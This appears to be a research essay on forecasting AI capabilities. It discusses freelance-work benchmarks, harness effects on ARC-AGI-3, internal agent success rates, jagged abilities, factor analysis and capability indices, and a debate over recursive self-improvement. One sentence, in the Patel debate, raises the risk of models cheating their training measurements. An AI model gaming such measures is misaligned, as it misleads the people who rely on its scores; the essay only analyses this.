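The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work than METR's software tasks. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total at more than $140,000 and 6,000 hours of professional work, so an average project cost about $600 and took about 25 hours. People compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects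 in which the agent's work is at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Some of the gain up to mid-2026 came from more favourable test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

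Results differed widely by type of project. In mid-2026, agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. They could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, although a skilled professional can do either fairly quickly. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better model than earlier systems had, but the prongs still looked unprofessional. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a renovated bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was crude and had no textures.

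The index has too few projects to give a precise success rate for each field. If the projects were spread evenly, each field would have about ten, and a score of 41% in one field would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons could not summarise these results, because agents did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that took people longer. A project's length can predict its difficulty within a single field such as coding, but across many fields the type of work matters more. For freelance work as a whole, a forecast that "AI can do 40-hour projects by 2027" would therefore be almost as uninformative as one that AI will reach a given level.

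Judging the work is also hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The AI judge then gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human judges gave it 8.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but made progress look much faster than it was. It often missed flaws because it could not operate the design software well enough to inspect the files.

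Even 41.3% does not mean that agents could take over 41.3% of remote jobs. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* notes that the index leaves out customer service, project management and anything that requires live contact with people. Each project is also well defined and mostly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, whereas a freelancer also has to find out what the client wants.

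### The same model with different tools

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. At each step, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The score compares how many actions the system needs with how many first-time human players need, and 100% means the system matched them on every level.

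The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%. These scores depend heavily on the "harness", the software around the model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

| Model | Ordinary setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 95.4% |
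| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup in the first row comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They did not retrain the model, but they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the gain. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports the two September scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100%.

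Two forecasters with the same view of GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities could therefore give scores 30 points apart and both be right, if one assumes the standard setup and the other the adapted one. The standard setup better predicts how a model will handle an unfamiliar problem with ordinary tools, while the adapted setup better predicts how it will perform for a business that can afford engineers to build software around it. An operating domain for AI has to specify the tools, much as an eye-screening system's clearance specifies the camera.

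### Where people use agents

Benchmarks measure what agents can do in a test, while usage data show which work people give them. Usage data from inside AI companies also show how often the agents succeed.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI published a more detailed picture in a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

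| Work given to agents at OpenAI | Period | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to October 2026 | 25% |
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| The same | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| The same | October 2026 | 35% |

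"Research intern" in effect describes a level of capability. The label is fair if people direct the work, but it would mislead anyone who expected the system to finish most half-day tasks alone. It also does not show that success rates vary more than threefold between two jobs in the same company.

These results look much weaker than the benchmark results. The technology writer Ramez Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so a forecaster who assumed a constant gap would still have been too optimistic.

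Naam discusses a weakness in the comparison, which is that researchers may give agents tasks that nobody could complete, while no benchmark would include such tasks. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign. If they assign harder work as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

Outside the AI companies, AI use is spread thinly over many occupations. In Anthropic's May 2026 data on Claude usage, document management specialists had the largest share, at 5.1%. The data cover only eight of the 23 tasks listed for that job. Use in an occupation can therefore grow for a long time before AI is used for most of its tasks. Usage is also an imperfect measure of AI ability, since people may avoid an AI that works well or rely on one that doesn't.

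### Whether the unevenness will last

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" when AI can easily do one task but cannot do another that seems equally hard to people. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that this may continue even as AI improves. Her example was models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to count how often two lines crossed.

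Toner gives four reasons. Developers can train a model intensively when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but not when success takes years to become clear, as in business strategy. Some work depends on context that is hard to write down. For example, a colleague of Toner's who manages CSET's finances through Georgetown's systems has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask about an exception. In some settings, adversaries try to trick the AI, which matters more to an army than to a laboratory. Many jobs that look purely mental also involve physical work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his own equipment and works out why they don't fit, and she doubts that an AI without such experience could give him good advice.

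The opposing view is that AI's weak areas are only lagging behind its strong ones, and that the lag will disappear once AI can act as a complete remote worker or carry out AI research, because it can then fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that this might be right. She also expects that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, so the dispute is mainly about the order and timing of developments before then.

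Several results support the view that these weaknesses were temporary lags. AI's ability at computer use grew about as fast as its ability at software, but two years behind. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 100% in eight months, and the best agent's score on freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

But OSWorld and ARC-AGI-3 can be scored automatically, so by Toner's first reason, progress on them should also be rapid. The freelance projects are better evidence for the lag, because people have to judge the results. METR's newest tasks are evidence against it, since models that could do a week of programming could not design one useful test. On physical work, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, when the best software horizons were hours long.

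OpenAI's figures don't fit either account neatly. Toner's first reason implies that code for serving models should be easy for agents, yet they succeeded at only 25% of it. Her other three reasons might explain this, for example if the code depends on undocumented knowledge of OpenAI's systems. But with four possible causes, her explanation can account for almost any gap afterwards, which makes it less useful for predicting the next one.

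Small gaps can matter a great deal when a job needs several skills. Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the idea of a jagged frontier, argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that a system is "only as functional as its worst components". He lists memory as a weakness that had barely improved, but expects some other bottlenecks to disappear as AI advances. METR likewise expects that when AI automates a whole field will depend on the last skills it acquires. Forecasting that date requires knowing how fast the slowest skill is improving. If that skill is judgement, METR's November 2026 results provide a starting point but not yet a trend.

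## Evidence for one general capability behind many tasks

AI may not be able to do a job that needs several skills until it learns the last of them. But forecasters would not need a separate date for each skill if all of them improved together, and on most benchmarks they do. Epoch AI compared how AI models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the models are in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model that is good at coding is usually good at mathematics too.

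This pattern is the best argument for forecasting a general quantity. AI models often reach the top of a new benchmark within one to three years, which is too short to show a long trend, and most kinds of work have no benchmark at all. A general measure can combine the short records from many benchmarks into one long record, and it may also help forecast performance on work that has no benchmark.

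### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, explained this. Researchers now use the same methods with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes. The usual steps are:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
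2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component.
4. Find the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue.
5. Do the same with random numbers, and keep only the components that are larger than those found in the random data.

Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis also separates out the variation specific to each test, but the two methods usually give similar results when the tests are strongly correlated.

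The first component's share of the variation depends on the correlations. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share is:

Share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component explains 78% of the variance in their standardized scores. It would explain 20% even if the tests were unrelated, because a component that equals one of the five tests already accounts for a fifth of the variance.

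Test scores could correlate because one underlying ability affects them all, or because each test draws on an overlapping set of smaller skills. Either could be true when a single factor explains a large share of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that one underlying ability causes it.

### One dimension or several

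Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie language models' performance across tasks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and others, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found only one, which they preferred to call "achievement" rather than intelligence because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that the results depend on which tests and models researchers choose.

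*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that a few dimensions were enough to describe the capabilities of about 100 public models. Scores on simple tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, which is more useful to a forecaster.

Most later studies have found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, covered the widest range of tests, including computer use, video and games.

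| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual share in tests of people at 40% to 60%. The most varied tests in the table have the lowest share, as expected if similar questions produce some of the agreement in the other tests.

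The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first dimension explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the second group had only four models, and the first dimension of four models' scores always explains at least a third of the variation. The drop is therefore very weak evidence of a trend, though it is a reason to repeat the analysis with more models.

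A strong factor in one family of tests may also differ from the factor in another. In *AGC-Bench*, the creativity factor remained after controlling for reasoning ability, so a forecaster could not fully predict a model's creativity from its reasoning ability alone.

### "Deep" or "contingent"

Burnham found a second, much smaller dimension and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and he thinks Anthropic built them that way on purpose.

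He then describes two explanations for the large first dimension. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they pay to improve them all because customers want them all.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the forecasts differ. Progress spreads to bookkeeping in a small company in the deep world even if no developer ever thinks about it, but in the contingent world only when someone pays for the data and training. Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though that training might also carry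 over to other tasks.

### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general dimension into a number for each model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which joins benchmarks by using models that have taken more than one of them. The formula for a model m and a benchmark b is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b measures how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer adjusts all of these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

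The formula can predict how a model would score on a test it hasn't taken. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, and model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. B's capability is then about 2 units higher than A's, and the hard test is about 2 units more difficult than the easy one. The formula therefore predicts that A would score about 12% on the hard test.

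The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Epoch AI later rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These points mean nothing in isolation, but Epoch AI converts them into expected benchmark scores. GPT-4, with about 126 points, scored 92% on a set of school-level word problems and 1% on a mock entrance exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock exam and 25% on FrontierMath.

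### How well the index predicts

An index is useful to forecasters only if it predicts results not used to build it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) provides the best test of the general approach, though it used a first component rather than the ECI. It sorted models by release date and used earlier models to predict later ones' scores on six benchmarks, leaving each benchmark out of the general measure when predicting scores on it.

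| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Rating from head-to-head comparisons (Elo) | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

This is good evidence that a model's general ability, as measured on some tests, helps predict its scores on others. But the result makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the researchers already knew the later models' scores on the other benchmarks, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

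The index also predicts time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizons using about 60% of the models. On the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. The split was random, so the test models came from the same years as the models used to fit the line.

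Newer models provide a harder check. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the extra 19 points imply 3.8 doublings, or a horizon of about 32 hours. Its reported horizon of about a working week is close to that, although METR's tests are unreliable at such lengths.

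The index's own growth has been harder to forecast. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have predicted slightly too low a score, because reasoning models were about to arrive. According to Epoch AI, the best score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Extending the faster rate from GPT-5's score in August 2025 gives about 168 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which even the faster trend would have reached about five months later.

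### Why a general factor may mislead

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* interprets its 75% figure partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The index has the same problem because its tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice. But similarity can't explain everything, because tests of different kinds correlate nearly as strongly as tests of the same kind.

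Differences in release date and scale could also produce a general factor. Across a whole primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Within one class, the link mostly disappears. Similarly, AI models released in 2019 are worse than those of 2025 at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks will be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates.

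*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that earlier methods, including scaling laws like Ruan's, wrongly treat a model's size as an ability. A statistical model that separates size from ability was better than the scaling laws at predicting scores on new tasks.

The backtest is evidence against the claim that time or scale alone explains the agreement across tasks. If release date explained all of it, release date would predict scores as well as the first component does, but its typical error was more than twice as large. The cause of the agreement may matter to a forecaster only if it changes. For example, if developers began to specialise instead of improving everything at once, past correlations would be a poor guide.

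A more serious problem for forecasting is that a factor found across models does not place a new task on the scale. The formula needs the task's difficulty and slope, and nobody can estimate these well when every model scores close to zero. Suppose models at 140 points complete 1% of a task and models at 150 complete 3%. The formula then predicts 50% success at 181 points, but if the second group completed 2% instead, it would predict 50% success at 205. If models gain 14 points a year, the difference between 2% and 3% moves the forecast by almost two years.

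Models with the same index can also perform very differently. In Epoch AI's data, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 and a version of OpenAI's o3-mini both had about 138.6 points, but Opus scored 40% on the mock Olympiad entrance exam and o3-mini scored 64%. Ability can even fall as the index rises. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compared the index with models' accuracy at predicting how quantities such as measles cases would change over time, and found that more capable models made worse forecasts when it mattered most.

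The tests also provide little evidence about physical work. Some use images, video or simulated worlds, but a model can do well on all of them without moving a physical object. A general model could plausibly learn to control robots once it has enough data and suitable hardware, but the correlations between on-screen tests are not evidence for this, because none of those tests measured control of a physical robot.

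### How an index differs from a level

Unlike a level, an index is calculated from test results, so nobody has to decide whether a model counts as "competent". It can also record progress that leaves a level unchanged. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 points and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, but the usual taxonomies put them at the same level. Since November 2026 the ECI has also come with probabilities that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance for Claude Fable 5.1.

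But a continuous scale does not necessarily have equal steps. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues instead that the statistical model determines the size of the steps, as with IQ scores. A straight line on the chart therefore need not mean steady progress in anything people care about.

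Forecasters also need to name the version of the index. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave Astra a score of 166, but by November it was 169. Epoch AI refits every score when new results arrive, and that month it also changed the method. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the results also depend on how perfect scores are handled. In the formula, only a model with infinite capability could score 100% on a benchmark, so someone has to decide how to treat a perfect score.

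Most importantly, an index score still has to be translated into ability in each domain. The score would show exactly which tasks a model can do only if all models mastered tasks in the same order, and they do not. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and these can rank models differently. In September, Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering. Specialised systems may score low or have no score. Waymo's driving software has no score, although it can drive a car and Claude Fable 5.2 cannot.

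### From mathematics to every field

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November 2026 that AI progress in one field will soon spread to all the others (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade away". He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

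Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. (He published a week before the announcement of the Riemann proof.) His argument has four steps:

1. AI is already extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems with answers that can be checked.
2. Much of AI research consists of similar problems. A new training method either makes models better or it does not, and a researcher can find one by being persistent and combining known ideas.
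3. AI will therefore soon be able to do AI research, and will fit years of progress into one.
4. Better learning methods help in every field, so the resulting models will be good at everything.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but "can't be my video editor". His main evidence is therefore the history of methods, not the general factor among today's models. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and those methods also spread.

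The second step has drawn the most objections. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about better models than new theories. His reply works as long as better models can come from testing many known ideas, but not if progress comes to depend on a new theory.

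Cindy Wu, another critic, argues that the hard part is turning vague goals into measurements that a model cannot cheat. Patel suggests some general measurements, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. This finding would be expected in Burnham's contingent world, where developers would have to collect data for every field. But Patel says the data improved mainly because of better filtering and artificial examples, neither of which requires AI researchers to be experts in each field.

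Some evidence supports the third step. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace human researchers at a leading company in 2027. According to Globaia, METR's evidence included Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so the forecast rests partly on a general index. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

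### Erdil's longer estimate

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil mainly doubts a software-only feedback loop, in which AI keeps finding better methods while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Patel's third step requires such a loop to continue for a long time. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence and puts the chance of it happening within three years at perhaps 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest and one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50%.

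Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates, 2030 and 2040, suggest. Patel's date is for AI that matches the best experts, while Erdil's is for full automation, which would include physical work and might need many more robots. In surveys, AI researchers have given dates decades apart for milestones that sound as similar as these. Patel also attaches no probability to 2030, so nobody can calculate how far apart the two forecasts are.

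### What would favour each side

More theorems would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that AI is excellent at mathematics. Robots that fold laundry would not settle it either. Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to do this at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, and to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games. These results would be more informative:

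| Result by the end of 2028 | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI does most of a company's research, and progress keeps accelerating with little extra computing power | Patel |
| AI does most of the research, but progress stays about twice as fast as before until more computing power arrives | Erdil |
| New models get much better at jobs that developers did not train them for, such as editing video for a client | Patel |
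| Those jobs improve only after developers buy data about them | Erdil, since each field would then need its own investment |

The last two rows resemble a test that Burnham proposed to distinguish his deep world from his contingent one. The test is to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained on and see whether scores on it rise with general capability. Burnham mentions that outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual. He also mentions that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is. Researchers could reduce this second problem by choosing the tasks and publishing the index's predictions before the new models come out.
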